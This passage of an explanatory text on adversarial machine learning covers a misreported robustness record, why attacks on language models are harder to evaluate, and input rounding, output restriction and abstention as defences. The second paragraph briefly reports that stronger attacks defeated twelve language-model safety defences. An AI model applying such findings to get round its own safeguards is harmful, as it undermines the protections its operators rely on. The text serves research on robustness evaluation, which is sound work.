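Mistakes of this kind still appear in papers. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, describes the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy. That figure comes from AutoAttack, and RobustBench had already lowered it to 73.10%, so the paper names the wrong network as the record holder. The error has little effect on Bunzel's argument, which concerns ordinary accuracy.

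Attacks that make small changes to images are easier to evaluate than most, because researchers agree on how large a change to allow and a program can check the label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on large language models lacks these advantages, and that its problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. No norm defines which changes to a prompt are small, and deciding whether an answer counts as the attacker's chosen output often takes judgement. Searching for an attack is also less effective, because text consists of separate tokens and an attacker cannot change it in small steps along a gradient. A failed attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and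 colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger attacks defeated twelve recent defences of language models' safety rules, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in their original evaluations.

### Restricting the inputs

A designer can also leave the network unchanged and restrict its input, but some restrictions only look effective. Suppose a system rounds every input value to one of eight evenly spaced values, about 36 brightness levels apart. A perturbation of 8 levels then has no effect on most input values, because they round to the same value as before. But if the perturbation pushes an input value across a rounding threshold, the rounded value changes by the full 36 levels. If the input values are spread evenly, this happens to about 22% of them, so the average change in the direction the attacker wants is 22% of 36, or about 8 levels, the same as without rounding.

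Rounding barely reduces the attacker's power against a linear classifier with thousands of inputs, because the output depends on the average change across them. But rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a plain PGD attack would fail. This is gradient masking again, and the attacker can avoid it by using the smooth replacement.

Restrictions that remove whole classes of input are more effective. A language model that accepts only typed text gives an attacker far less control than one that accepts arbitrary vectors, as Fort's attacks on Pythia-70M showed. A system that accepts only 10,000 approved pictures can produce at most 10,000 different outputs, and its designer can check them all in advance. Few useful systems can be that strict. A classifier for new photographs has to accept pictures nobody has seen before, including altered ones.

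### Restricting the outputs

Limiting the outputs gives a guarantee that holds whatever the network does. If the software around a speech recogniser acts only on twenty fixed commands, no recording can make it act on any other. The attacker can still aim for any of the twenty, which is easier if the software picks the command closest to the transcript than if it requires an exact match.

Removing one output can even let an attacker produce another that was impossible before. In the four-input classifier, no valid input gets the label "dog", because "ship" has a higher logit than "dog" whenever "cat" is low enough for "dog" to beat it. Suppose the designer considers "ship" too dangerous an answer and has the system return whichever of the other two labels has the higher logit. At ε = 0.4, the attacker can now get "dog" by setting the inputs to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which gives "cat" a logit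 of 0.8 and "dog" a logit of 1.0. The change raises the smallest budget that causes any error only from 0.333 to 0.375.

Another option is to let the system decline to answer when the network is unsure. If the system requires a probability of 0.9, the attacker has to raise the target's logit about 2.2 above its rival's when there is one serious competitor. This takes a larger perturbation, which may exceed the budget on a robust network. But a threshold of 0.9 would also reject a large share of ordinary photographs, since Salvatore and colleagues put the typical confidence of robust networks at 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images the networks classify correctly. The rule also makes it easy for an attacker to stop the system from answering, because lowering the network's confidence takes a smaller change than moving it to another class.
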